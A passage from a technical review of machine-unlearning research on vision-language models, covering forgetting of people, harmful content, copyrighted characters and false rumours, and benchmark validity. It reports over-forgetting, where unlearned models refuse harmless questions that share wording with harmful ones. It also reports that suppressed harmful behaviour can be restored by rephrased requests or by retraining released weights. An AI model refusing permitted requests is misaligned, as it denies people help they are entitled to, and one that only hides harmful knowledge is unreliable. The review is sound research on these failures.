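Forgetting people did moderate harm to the scenes, with the scene score averaging 0.88 across the six methods that Xu and colleagues tested. Removing events lowered recognition of the people in them to 84.5 per cent on average. Refusal training seemed to leave recognition of people almost intact when the target was an event, but only because it hardly removed the event.

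The model's recognition of other people suffered far more. Every method made it forget most of the 180 people it should have kept, and even with the best method, gradient difference, it named only 21.5 per cent of them. It still recognised 72 to 87 per cent of the well-known figures in a separate set, so it hadn't stopped naming people altogether. It may have lost the invented names as a group because it learned them all in the same fine-tuning. Scope can't reveal this damage because it compares a person with a scene, not one person with another, so it would miss a model that describes the marathon perfectly but can't identify any of the runners.

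The reference model's high scores depend on the dataset's design. Xu and colleagues delete whole images, but the reference model still describes the deleted scenes well because its training data includes each scene with 180 other people. Most real photos have no such duplicates. If Marta appeared only in photos with Ilka, deleting Ilka's photos would also remove Marta from the training data, and the reference model would learn about neither of them.

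Removing people and events together was harder than removing either alone. With gradient difference, forgetting fell from 98.9 per cent when people were removed alone to 55.0 per cent when they were removed with events, and the corresponding scores for events fell from 0.58 to 0.36. With a related method that keeps the model's outputs on retained data close to the originals, forgetting fell from 100 to 36.4 per cent for people and from 0.55 to 0.34 for events. Retention of other people improved, to 39.7 per cent with gradient difference, though this is expected when a model forgets less.

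Xu and colleagues suspect an imbalance in the data, because one event comes with pictures of all 200 people, while one person comes with only 40 pictures. Their remedy shows the model fewer event images early in training and gives names, events and retained data separate weights in the loss:

$$L = -0.3\,L_{\text{names}} - 0.2\,L_{\text{events}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{retain}}.$$

Adding this to gradient difference raised forgetting to 63.5 per cent for people and 0.47 for events. But it also cut recognition of the people the model was supposed to keep from 39.7 to 28.3 per cent.

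### The links between records

People also share records. A model might forget Ilka's face and address and still identify her through her brother's file. Sun and colleagues built IDUnlearn-Bench, released in September 2026, to test for this. It has 60 invented people, each with 25 attributes and about 24 images, including faces, fingerprints, medical and travel documents, and pictures that connect them to someone else in the set. The model learns from direct questions such as "What is Anna Schmidt's ID number?" The 4,860 test questions, 81 for each person, cover four families of access path:

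- **Attribute access** goes from a person to a fact. Given a name, face or fingerprint, the model has to supply an address or a date of birth.
- **Identity access** goes the other way, from a fact or document to the person. In some of the documents, the researchers have masked the name.
- **Identity binding** asks whether two pieces of evidence, such as two photos or a face and a document, belong to the same person.
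- **Identity reconstruction** combines clues, for example by using someone's relationship to another person to work out who they are.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly when trained with MMUnlearner to forget five people. Here, the method changes only weights in the language model.

| Model | Attribute access | Identity access | Binding | Reconstruction |
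|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 10.5 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| After learning the profiles | 98.6 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 71.1 |
| After unlearning, forgotten people | 44.8 | 49.1 | 100.0 | 75.6 |
| After unlearning, retained people | 93.7 | 69.5 | 81.6 | 66.3 |

Direct recall of attributes fell from 98.57 to 44.76 per cent, while reconstruction rose from 71.11 to 75.56 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that reducing one privacy risk can increase another. But the rise is only two more correct answers, from 32 to 34 out of 45 (nine questions for each of five people). The result does show that reconstruction didn't fall, even though the model lost more than half of its direct recall.

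When the same method had to remove only one person from the same model, reconstruction fell from eight correct answers out of nine to one. Sun and colleagues warn that single-target tests therefore understate what survives a larger request. That may be right, but the single-target run also did much more damage to attribute recall for retained people, which dropped to 68.6 per cent, against 93.7 per cent in the five-target run. The two runs therefore seem to differ in the strength of the edit as well as the number of people removed.

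Reconstruction scores also need a baseline, because LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.2 per cent on the questions about the five people before it had learned anything about them. The language-only version of MMUnlearner left Qwen3-VL-8B with a reconstruction score of 33.3 per cent, close to the 28.9 per cent the model scored before it was taught about them. Against that baseline, the model had forgotten most of what it could reconstruct, but its attribute recall for retained people also fell, from 100 to 64.0 per cent.

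The binding score is the hardest to interpret because every question shows two pieces of evidence about the same person, so the right answer is always yes. A model that always answers yes scores 100 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to all 480 questions before learning about any of these people, so Sun and colleagues exclude the LLaVA models from their conclusions about binding.

The problem may extend to other models. On Qwen3-VL-2B, the three versions of MMUnlearner raised binding for the forgotten people from 42.5 per cent to between 70.0 and 92.5, which Sun and colleagues interpret as an increased risk of linking someone's records. But binding for the retained people also rose, from 34.1 per cent to between 54.3 and 74.3, so the model may simply have become more inclined to answer yes. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the language-only version raised binding for the forgotten people from 65.0 to 77.5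 per cent and lowered it for the retained people. A general tendency to answer yes wouldn't explain that, but the rise amounts to five answers out of 40. Adding pairs from different people would show which explanation is right, since a model that really links records should answer no to those.

Some binding questions may not need memory either. A model that compares faces well could match two photos of a complete stranger, so forgetting Ilka wouldn't stop it from recognising that two photos in front of it show the same woman. In *MultiPriv*, the source of the profiles that IDUnlearn-Bench expands, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on linking scattered pictures and documents to one individual. They report that 60 per cent of widely used models could do this, with accuracy of up to 80 per cent.

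The evidence on reverse questions is easier to interpret. Sun and colleagues tested facts that the model could originally recall in both directions, from person to attribute and from attribute to person. After language-only MMUnlearner was applied to Qwen3-VL-4B, the model could still recall 40 per cent of these facts from person to attribute and all of them from attribute to person. It might fail to give Ilka's ID number when asked about her, yet name her when shown the number. The pattern was the opposite on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a developer would have to test both directions.

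### Facts that belong to two people

Many facts about Ilka are also true of other people. In IDUnlearn-Bench, models retained these shared facts after unlearning far more often than unique ones. Averaged over 15 MMUnlearner runs, the models could still give a forgotten person's gender through at least one access path in every case and their nationality in 83 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for addresses and 31 per cent for ID numbers. They could still give a person's medication, which is highly private, in 99 per cent of cases, mainly because 41 of the 60 people take none, so "None" is usually right.

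When the correct answer is a value that many people share, giving it doesn't prove that the model remembers the person, since the model must keep using that value for others. Lowering the score to zero would mean teaching the model to avoid a common answer whenever her name comes up, so it would treat her differently from someone it had never seen.

Relationships pose a different difficulty because each one is a fact about two people. "Ilka is Jonas's sister" is part of both her record and his. IDUnlearn-Bench puts all of a forgotten person's relationships in the forget set. If Ilka is forgotten and Jonas's retained profile lists the same relationship, the fact is also in the retain set, and training pushes the model away from it and towards it at the same time.

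Deleting the sentence wouldn't be enough anyway if the model could work it out from others. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied this for text alone. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $U$ the facts that unlearning removes, and $\Omega(K \setminus U)$ everything that follows from the rest by a given set of rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

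$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U).$$

In the researchers' example, the target is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the third under the researchers' rules, so at least one of them must also be removed. Removing the first erases a fact about Xavier's marriage, and removing the second erases the fact that he is Wyatt's father, though neither man asked for any removal.

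The definition doesn't determine which facts to delete. Wu and colleagues call a set of deletions minimal if no smaller part of it would prevent the target from being deduced, and one target can have several minimal sets. They built a dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules of deduction. For more than half the family facts they examined, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. They tried four unlearning methods on four language models. When removing a single fact, the methods either left enough other facts to deduce it or destroyed more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses the choice of deletions by tracing a target fact back to the premises that support it.

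A picture's caption can also identify Ilka, even if the model no longer recognises her face. "Jonas Brandner with his sister" identifies the woman next to him to anyone who can find out his sister's name. To prevent this, the developer has to remove either the caption's link between the two people or the sister's name from Jonas's record. As a compromise, the model could keep the fact that Jonas has a sister but forget who she is, much as AUVIC's answer still described a man with blonde hair but dropped his name. Jonas would lose a little of his record, and anyone who learned Ilka's name from another source could still find her.

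## Is removing harmful, copyrighted or false content the same problem?

Dangerous content is harder to specify for removal than a named person such as Ilka Brandner, because the request describes only a kind of answer and nobody can list the training examples behind it. A model could piece together instructions for making a weapon from a banned manual, a chemistry textbook and a news report, and it might still produce them if it had never seen the manual. Copyrighted characters and false rumours are easier to identify, but the model should respond differently to questions about each after unlearning them.

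Harm may also come from combining a picture and a question that are each harmless alone. "How do I make this?" is harmless under a photo of a loaf of bread and dangerous under a photo of a bomb. Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues give a similar example in *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), where a child and a bottle of wine are each harmless but a child drinking the wine is not. They define the target as two objects and the relation between them. Training pushes pictures of the target away from its captions, but keeps pictures and captions together for each object alone, for the same relation between other objects, and for other relations between the same two objects.

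The experiment is small and uses the caption-matching model CLIP, with a child eating a hamburger as a harmless stand-in for the target. CLIP's similarity score between the target and a reworded caption fell from 0.30 to −0.39, while the scores for things it should keep moved by 0.06 at most. So training can separate one combination from its parts. But CLIP usually gives a low positive score to a caption that merely doesn't fit, so a strongly negative score suggests that the model now actively suppresses the match.

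### Refusing the question instead of the harm

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEraser*, built a benchmark for removing harmful knowledge from vision-language models. They point out that a privacy target is usually a word or a phrase, whereas harmful knowledge takes a sentence or a passage to express. Their 3,000 images, 2,400 of them harmful, cover weapons, illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography. The questions form three sets of 9,600:

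- the forget set, harmful questions about harmful images, with the harmful answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B itself gave;
- the retain set, harmless questions about the same subjects and about what the same images show;
- the prompt decouple set, which pairs the forget set's questions with harmless images.

The forget set is a sample of the model's own behaviour and was never in its training data, so there is no reference model for it.

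The table gives three measures for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful questions that get a harmful answer, and the refusal rate is the percentage that the model declines. Both are measured on harmful examples that weren't used in training. The safe answer refusal rate (SARR) is the percentage of questions from the forget set that the model refuses when they come with a harmless image. KL minimisation is the variant of gradient difference that preserves the model's original outputs on retained data.

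| Method | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmful questions | SARR | SARR with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.5 | 10.4 | 0.0 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 28.5 |
| Gradient difference | 1.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 28.0 |
| KL minimisation | 1.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 28.9 |
| Refusal training | 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 |

Every method stopped almost all the harmful answers, but only refusal training made the model decline to answer. The others made it produce meaningless text. A refusal is the best available answer to a harmful question, although in a privacy test it might suggest that the model still has the information.

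The SARR column shows that, after unlearning, the models failed on every question from the forget set, even when the picture was harmless. Chen and colleagues call this over-forgetting and conclude that the models had learned to reject the wording of the questions without forgetting the harmful knowledge. In the bread example, the model would have learned to reject "How do I make this?" regardless of the picture.

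Their remedy, the prompt decouple loss, trains the model to give its original answers when those questions come with harmless images. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{decouple}}.$$

SARR fell to about 30 per cent with every method, and to between 27 and 32 per cent on the 13-billion-parameter model. General ability also recovered somewhat. With gradient difference, the average score on standard picture benchmarks rose from 26.1 to 50.7, compared with 64.4 for the original model. These results depend heavily on the balance of weights. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.5 while lowering the other two weights to 0.25 brought SARR back to 100 per cent.

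SARR seems to count gibberish as refusal, since gradient ascent scores 100 per cent despite never producing a refusal to a harmful question. A low SARR doesn't guarantee a working model. With the remedy, gradient ascent's SARR fell to 28.5 per cent, but GPT-4o still scored its answers to the harmless questions in the retain set at only 2 out of 100. The remedy also trains on the same kind of pair that SARR tests, so the results probably make it look better than it is. Even at a SARR of 30 per cent, the model refuses nearly one in three harmless questions that share their wording with a harmful one.

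### Is unlearning from text enough?

Before SafeEraser, there was evidence that developers could do without harmful images altogether. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained only the language model inside LLaVA, using only text. They reasoned that whatever form a request takes, it ends up in the language model. Their loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell(\text{harmful answer}) + \ell(\text{refusal}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{current}).$$

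The first is gradient ascent on harmful answers, the second is ordinary refusal training on the same questions, and the third keeps the model's behaviour on harmless questions close to the original.

Unlearning from text alone cut the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 75.7 to 7.5 per cent on one set of harmful requests combining an image with text, and from 37.5 to 1.8 per cent on another, as judged by Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier. Training took 2.2 hours. Unlearning from images and text together took 14.7 hours and left rates of 28.5 and 21.0 per cent. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that multimodal data brought no benefit, but the comparison was uneven because their multimodal forget set came from one small collection of similar examples. They attributed its weaker results to this poor coverage.

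The tests may also have been too easy for a text-only method. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that the questions in existing safety benchmarks often describe the dangerous content of the image, so a model can refuse based on the text alone. On a benchmark without this leak from image to text, models with text-only safety training did worse than those trained on image-text pairs. Chen and colleagues also designed SafeEraser to avoid the leak.

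In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in both directions, using the same three-term loss on three models that connect images to language differently. Unlearning from text brought the attack success rate on images below 0.5 per cent in all three. Unlearning from images carried over to text less reliably. On 72 text questions about the same harmful subjects, the rate fell from 36.1 to 13.9 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, from 31.9 to 9.7 for IDEFICS and from 15.3 to 2.8 for InstructBLIP.

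UNLINK-VL showed the opposite asymmetry for facts about people and things. The difference may arise because the images used to test text-based unlearning here contained written requests, which a model can read without recognising anyone. The result provides little evidence about photographs that are dangerous because of what they show.

Balaji and colleagues also tried unlearning from images while changing only the vision encoder or only the part that connects it to the language model. Neither approach affected the model's answers to text questions. Freezing the language model, as some methods for forgetting a face do, would therefore leave harmful content available through text prompts.

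Their own method, CrossInf, estimates which parts of the language model link the two kinds of input most strongly and unlearns only there. It needs a few examples in the other modality to find those parts, but doesn't train on them. On LLaVA-1.5 it cut the number of harmful answers to the text questions from ten out of 72 to one. The true number could be higher, because Llama Guard missed 74 per cent of the unsafe answers that models gave after unlearning, judging by a sample from the whole study that three people graded without knowing which model had written each answer. Balaji and colleagues also brought back much of the suppressed behaviour by presenting requests differently. They conclude that unlearning changed what the models tend to say without erasing the knowledge.

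### Holes in harmless knowledge

Over-forgetting damages answers to harmless questions that repeat the wording of harmful ones. The damage can also spread to answers that merely have a similar structure. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowledge hole as unintended damage to harmless requests that lie close to the forget set in the model's internal representations. General benchmarks miss these holes because their questions lie far from the forget set.

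To find them, the researchers had GPT-4o reduce the harmful answers in SafeEraser to frameworks such as "follow these steps" and stock phrases such as "pack the mixture tightly into". GPT-4o then used these to write new requests on topics like cooking, event planning and home repairs. In one, the user asks for help opening a stubborn jar and lists two methods they have already considered. The researchers checked all 800 requests by hand, and GPT-4o graded the models' replies from 1 to 10. The table shows these grades beside the percentage of harmful questions that still got a harmful answer.

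| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmful answers | LLaVA-1.5-7B, grade on harmless requests | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, harmful answers | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, grade on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.0 | 7.17 | 17.0 | 7.19 |
| KL minimisation | 60.3 | 2.85 | 24.8 | 7.13 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.02 |
| Refusal training | 5.4 | 3.96 | 5.6 | 2.67 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 1.47 | 0.0 | 1.19 |
| SPAR | 0.0 | 7.07 | 80.3 | 7.16 |

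RMU removed every harmful answer from LLaVA-1.5-7B and slightly raised its score on MM-Vet, a general benchmark, from 23.8 to 25.3. Neither result showed that the model could no longer give a useful answer to an ordinary request for step-by-step help. Refusal training did less damage to the quality of answers, partly because it made LLaVA decline 32.5 per cent of the harmless requests.

You et al. describe the holes as a systematic result of unlearning that standard tests don't show. This description fits RMU and refusal training but not the other two methods, NPO and KL minimisation. NPO reduced every general benchmark score to zero, so standard tests do show its damage. KL minimisation removed hardly any of LLaVA's harmful answers and increased the number from Qwen.

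Their remedy, SPAR, adds two protections to RMU. It assumes that the strongest directions in a model's internal activity carry general sentence structure and the weaker ones carry specific content. The researchers take the two strongest directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, from a frozen copy of the model that has trained only on the retain set. Before computing the forgetting loss, they subtract part of those directions from the activity $h_j$ at each word of the answer:

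$$h_j' = h_j - \sum_{r=1}^{2} w_{jr}\,(h_j^{\top} v_r)\,v_r.$$

The weight $w_{jr}$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is larger for words that align more closely with $v_r$. The forgetting loss then acts mainly on what is left. The second protection trains the model on the harmful answers with their content words masked and the image blank, so it keeps the sentence patterns.

This worked almost perfectly on LLaVA, but on Qwen, SPAR raised the rate of harmful answers from 17.0 per cent before unlearning to 80.3 per cent. You et al. suspect that Qwen's smaller internal representation mixes structure with content. When they switched off the subtraction, the rate fell to 18.7 per cent, which they take as a sign that forgetting still works without it. But that is still above the original rate, while RMU on its own reached zero, so the second protection seems to have cancelled the forgetting. Qwen already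 refused most harmful questions before unlearning, and training on the phrasing of harmful answers may have taught it to comply.

The requests mainly test patterns in text. You et al. leave gaps in visual recognition to later work, such as when a model forgets weapons and then struggles to recognise tools.

### Copyrighted characters and logos

When a developer removes copyrighted content, the target has a name and a look. CoVUBench, the benchmark in *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, uses 20 invented characters and logos to avoid copying anyone's property. Each begins as a written profile with a personality, a main ability and the name of its fictional world. An image generator then makes pictures of it in different scenes and forms, including action figures and T-shirt prints. The researchers checked the results against trademark databases and with reverse image search.

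The 2,420 question pairs cover appearance and background story. A text question might name a character and ask for its main ability, while the matching picture question asks for the ability of "the character shown in the image". The model first learns all 20 concepts by fine-tuning, then must forget 5 per cent of the training data, or one concept's worth.

The scores measure what two parties want. The copyright holder wants the protected details gone from the model's answers, for new pictures and wordings as well as the original ones. The company that runs the model wants its answers about everything else to stay the same. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on scales from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The first two columns show how many key words are missing from answers about the forgotten content.

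| Method | Forgotten, original questions | Forgotten, new questions | Retained, word overlap | Retained, key words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 82.1 | 86.4 | 50.5 | 93.6 |
| KL minimisation | 72.1 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 95.1 |
| NPO | 42.5 | 39.2 | 60.9 | 98.1 |
| DPO | 11.3 | 10.2 | 72.0 | 98.5 |
| Gradient difference | 7.5 | 10.7 | 53.8 | 98.5 |

No method satisfied both parties. Gradient ascent removed most of the protected details but lowered word overlap on retained content from 78.2 to 50.5. DPO, which here trains the model to prefer a refusal, did the least damage but removed very little. Gradient difference damaged the wording of retained answers almost as much as gradient ascent did, and it still did not remove the protected details.

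The paper calls the results of DPO and gradient difference a "superficial refusal strategy" because both methods score above 90 on another measure, which is meant to rise as answers move away from the truth. That reading is hard to accept, because a model that refused wouldn't still produce about 90 per cent of the key words, and gradient difference doesn't train on refusals. The measure also falls as forgetting improves, so the reported figures seem to show similarity to the correct answer, which would mean that these models hadn't forgotten.

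KL minimisation had the same weakness with picture questions as gradient ascent, so a T-shirt print could still prompt the model to give the background story after the typed name no longer did. Both methods also reduced performance on picture questions about retained characters more than on text questions about them. When the forget set grew to 20 per cent of the data, gradient ascent, KL minimisation and NPO removed all the targeted content, but the word-overlap and key-word scores on retained content fell to zero.

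Forgetting also depended on the type of target, with NPO's forgetting score about 25 points higher for characters than for logos. The researchers suspect that NPO suppresses a long background story more easily than the direct link between a logo and its name.

CoVUBench is motivated by the "right to be forgotten", but that right protects people's personal data. Copyright protects how a work expresses something and generally doesn't stop anyone from stating facts about the work. A model that can name a character's main ability hasn't necessarily copied anything, and its maker may have good reason to let it discuss films and brands. CoVUBench measures whether a model has lost all knowledge of a character, which is more than many copyright holders could demand. Because the models it tests produce only text, it can't test whether a model would redraw the character.

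### False rumours

False content needs to be corrected as well as removed, because people who ask about the subject should get the truth. *OFFSIDE* (2025) studies this with rumours about football transfers. It covers 80 players from 20 Premier League clubs, with 640 images and 15,680 question records, half with pictures and half text-only. The researchers chose the images and wrote the questions by hand, and two football experts reviewed them.

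Each player has three images from real periods at clubs, one image tied to a transfer rumour, three for testing and one for teaching the correct facts later. Every image comes with 14 questions. Eight ask about things that are the same in all of a player's pictures, such as height and date of birth, and six ask about details specific to that image, such as the transfer fee. Qwen2.5-VL first learns the rumours along with the real careers, and then has to unlearn the rumours in one of four settings:

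- **Complete unlearning** removes all 14 answers attached to the rumour image.
- **Selective unlearning** removes only the six specific ones.
- **Corrective relearning** teaches the correct facts after complete unlearning.
- **Unimodal unlearning** uses text alone.

GPT-4o graded answers on a scale that nominally runs from 1 to 10. The table shows grades for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first on the rumour image after complete unlearning, then on the rumour image and the corrected facts after relearning. A high grade on the rumour image means the model still gives the answers it should have unlearned.

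| Method | Rumour image, after unlearning | Rumour image, after relearning | Corrected facts, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 9.86 | 8.36 | 9.26 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.97 | 8.49 | 9.22 |
| Gradient difference | 6.56 | 7.87 | 9.23 |
| KL minimisation | 0.57 | 4.55 | 9.19 |
| Refusal training | 1.59 | 8.23 | 9.22 |
| NPO | 8.41 | 7.95 | 9.21 |

Teaching a model the truth doesn't by itself remove the rumour. Without any unlearning, the model learned the corrected facts almost perfectly and still scored 8.36 on the rumour image. Refusal training seemed to have removed most of the rumour, but after the correction the model scored as high on it as one that had never unlearned anything. KL minimisation did best, halving the rumour score while keeping the truth score nearly the same, although it was much less effective on the 3-billion-parameter model.

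The rise from 0.57 to 4.55 after KL minimisation could come entirely from relearned true facts, although *OFFSIDE* treats it as evidence that even this method had only concealed the rumour. Complete unlearning also removes the player's height, date of birth and other true facts, and the relearning image teaches eight of the same 14 answers again. A model that recovered only those eight, and got every transfer detail wrong, would average about 6. The grades above 8 for gradient ascent and refusal training are too high to explain this way.

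The model scored 3.67 on these questions before learning any rumours, so KL minimisation's 0.57 is lower than where it started. The selective setting avoids some of this problem by leaving the shared facts alone. On the smaller model, refusal training lowered the grade on the six specific answers from 6.40 to 2.85, and the grade on shared facts only from 8.74 to 7.97.

Unlearning also looked more successful when models answered freely than when they answered multiple-choice questions. After refusal training in the complete setting, the 7-billion-parameter model still picked the rumour in 62.9 per cent of multiple-choice answers, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning and 49.4 per cent before it had learned the rumours. Unlearning from text alone worked poorly on rumours tied to pictures, which is consistent with UNLINK-VL.

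None of the methods dealt with rumours that are visible in the image. If a doctored photo shows a player holding up the shirt of a club he never joined, a model can read the false transfer from the photo without recalling anything from training. *OFFSIDE* counts this as a failure of unlearning, but a model never trained on the rumour would make the same mistake. To avoid it, a model would need evidence that the photo is unreliable.

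### Unlearning, safety training or editing?

A reference model would behave differently in each of these tasks. If a developer removed every picture and description of a character from the training data and retrained, the new model would describe the character as it would any unfamiliar character. CoVUBench requires this behavior, so removing copyrighted content is close to ordinary unlearning, provided that the developer wants the model to lose everything about the work.

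For harmful content, the reference model would probably give the wrong kind of answer, because a model that had never read a bomb-making manual would have no particular reason to refuse a question about bombs and might try to help. SafeEraser rewards refusal, so its task is policy-defined removal. Refusal training, a standard form of safety training, scored best overall.

There is still a case for calling some of this work unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues compared unlearning with training on refusals and normal answers, using the same image data for both. On one test, the attack success rate was 28.5 per cent after unlearning and 61.1 per cent after the other training. They argue that pushing the model away from harmful answers generalises better than teaching it a fixed reply. But safety training on more varied examples lowered the rate to 7.9 per cent, close to the 7.5 per cent they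 got from text-only unlearning. The variety of examples seems to matter at least as much as the type of loss.

The stronger argument is about whether the information remains in the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may be satisfied with reliable refusals. If it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing, and only removing the information would protect against that. There is little evidence that current methods do this. Low rates of harmful answers don't establish it, and Anilkumar and colleagues note that surveys of the field commonly find current methods closer to suppressing information than removing it.

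Correcting a rumour also requires more than unlearning. A model that had never seen the rumour wouldn't repeat it, but it might not give the right answer about where the player went either. Replacing a false answer with a true one is usually called model editing. The *OFFSIDE* results suggest that unlearning can be a useful first step, since KL minimisation followed by correction left less of the rumour than correction alone.

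| Content | Target | Desired answer | How removal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A kind of answer, including one that only the image and question together call for | A refusal, with normal answers when the same question comes with a harmless picture | The model still helps, or it rejects innocent questions that resemble the harmful ones |
| Copyrighted | A character or logo, its name and its background story | A description of what is visible, as if the character were new | A picture still brings out the story, or the model loses other characters too |
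| False | A particular claim about a person or event | The correct fact, or an admission of ignorance if the truth is unknown | The rumour survives beside the truth, or true facts about the same person disappear |

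## How far do the tests resemble a real removal request?

Most experiments so far removed facts that researchers had taught the model shortly beforehand. A real request would usually concern something the model learned in its original training, from material that nobody has listed, and other requests would follow. The person asking would also expect the removal to work on photos that were not used in the unlearning.

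The main advantage of planted knowledge is that it makes a reference model practical to train. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the invented people and a second copy, the reference, on only those the model should still know after unlearning. With pre-trained knowledge, they would have to repeat the original training without the target. *MLUBench* has no reference model and cites the compute this retraining would take as the reason.

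The disadvantage of planting invented facts in a model to test unlearning is that nothing else the model learned depends on them. A real footballer, unlike an invented pharmacist, also appears in match reports, club histories and other people's biographies. Such tests do resemble one real case, in which a company has fine-tuned a model on a client's records and must later delete some of them.

SALMUBench sits between the two. Selvas-Sala and colleagues trained two CLIP models from scratch on the same 400 million pairs of images and captions, and exposed only one of them to 60,000 invented links between people and private details. The clean model never saw those links, so it is a true reference. On the sensitive data, it scored almost the same as an independently trained CLIP model, so the target doesn't depend on one particular training run. But CLIP takes far less compute to train than a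 model that answers questions.

### Did the model know the target at all?

A test of forgetting means little if the model never learned the facts. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench, then showed it the portraits and had it continue the sentence "The name of the person in the image is". Even after fine-tuning, the model gave the right names a low probability. The original model gave the right names of 20 real public figures a much higher probability.

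The ReMem paper attributes the problem to two features of the benchmarks. They have few questions about each person, and the questions almost never give the name alongside the photo, so the model has to learn the face and the fact at the same time. In tests with a single invented person, the model learned best when 70 per cent of the questions included the name. The paper's own benchmark, ReMem, uses the same mix for 20 people, with 100 questions each. After training on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the exact answer 91.5 per cent of the time, and 81.3 per cent on new pictures and wordings, compared with about 13 per cent on both before training.

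Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, turn this concern into a test that an experiment must pass before anyone interprets its results. Their validity gate compares the original model $M$, trained on the forget and retain sets, with a reference $M^*$ trained on the retain set alone. Writing $A_F$ and $A_R$ for accuracy on the two sets, they require

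$$A_F(M) - A_F(M^*) \ge 0.15 \quad\text{and}\quad |A_R(M) - A_R(M^*)| \le 0.03.$$

The first condition means the model learned something from the forget set that it couldn't have worked out without it. The second means the two models are equally good at everything else. No question may appear in both the forget set and the retain set, which is easy to get wrong. MMBench, a general picture benchmark, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split puts copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set.

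The gate also checks that the scorer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and that the training code does what the researchers intended. When Khan and colleagues trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data) instead of the intended number, the model memorised almost nothing specific to the forget set, yet the program finished without an error.

MLLMU-Bench failed because the original model answered 18.9 per cent of the forget questions correctly and the reference model 6.2 per cent, a gap of 0.127 against a threshold of 0.15. Khan and colleagues admit that this threshold is a choice, and the benchmark would have passed at 0.12. Their better argument is that any differences between methods within so narrow a range are about as large as the sampling error on 100 questions. Still, the failure is due as much to the training recipe as to the benchmark. With longer and stronger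 training on a smaller set of MLLMU-Bench profiles, the model named the right person in 62.2 per cent of cases and the reference model in none.

The experiments that passed are very different from a privacy request. They make a model forget 100 random questions from MMBench or from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The reference still answers 77 to 85 per cent of these questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B and a related model, BakLLaVA, had also mostly memorised the questions as printed. Their advantage over the reference shrank from about 0.2 to between 0.05 and 0.11 when the answer options were reordered.

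Comparing unlearned models with a reference model revealed differences that forget scores alone would have missed. Khan and colleagues produced 234 unlearned models, of which 170 still did well on the retain set. Of those, 132 had moved closer to the reference's accuracy scores, but 159 had moved further from its internal activity. When the answer options were reordered after training that had already shuffled them, unlearned models recovered 25 per cent of the ScienceQA answers they seemed to have forgotten, while the reference recovered 6 per cent of the answers it had got wrong.

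### Real concepts and new pictures

GEMMU, which Chew and colleagues released in October 2026, tests the unlearning of real knowledge but has no reference model. It covers 139 concepts, each with five images for unlearning and ten different ones for testing, and the test questions are also reworded. The researchers applied nine methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, tuning each method separately using only the training examples.

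To compare real with planted knowledge, they also taught the models 40 of CLEAR's invented authors and 40 invented landmarks. They then ran NPO with identical settings on the real and planted concepts. Accuracy on the planted concepts collapsed within the first epoch, while accuracy on real faces and landmarks fell much more slowly. The difference was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others ruined the model.

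Chew and colleagues attribute the difference to entanglement, but shallow learning could produce it too. If fine-tuning leaves only a weak trace, as Kwon and colleagues found, that trace should be quick to erase. The planted people in ReMem, whom the models had learned thoroughly, were harder to erase. After five epochs of NPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave the exact answer to 22 per cent of questions that named a person it was meant to forget, and the 13-billion-parameter version did so for 36 per cent. This comparison is rough because the settings differ from GEMMU's. A cleaner experiment would train the model on planted facts until it had learned them as thoroughly as the real ones, then compare how quickly unlearning removes each kind.

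Models also forgot less on unseen examples than on the ones used for unlearning, and this gap was much larger when the concept was shown in a picture than when it was named. Unlike a password, which is always the same string, Tokyo Tower looks different from different streets, so a model can learn to fail on five photos of it and still recognise it in a sixth.

Training settings can change which method performs best. On LLaVA, RMU clearly beat KL minimisation at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, where KL minimisation seemed not to work at all. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL minimisation won by a wide margin. A benchmark that uses the same learning rate for every method could therefore produce either ranking, depending on the rate chosen.

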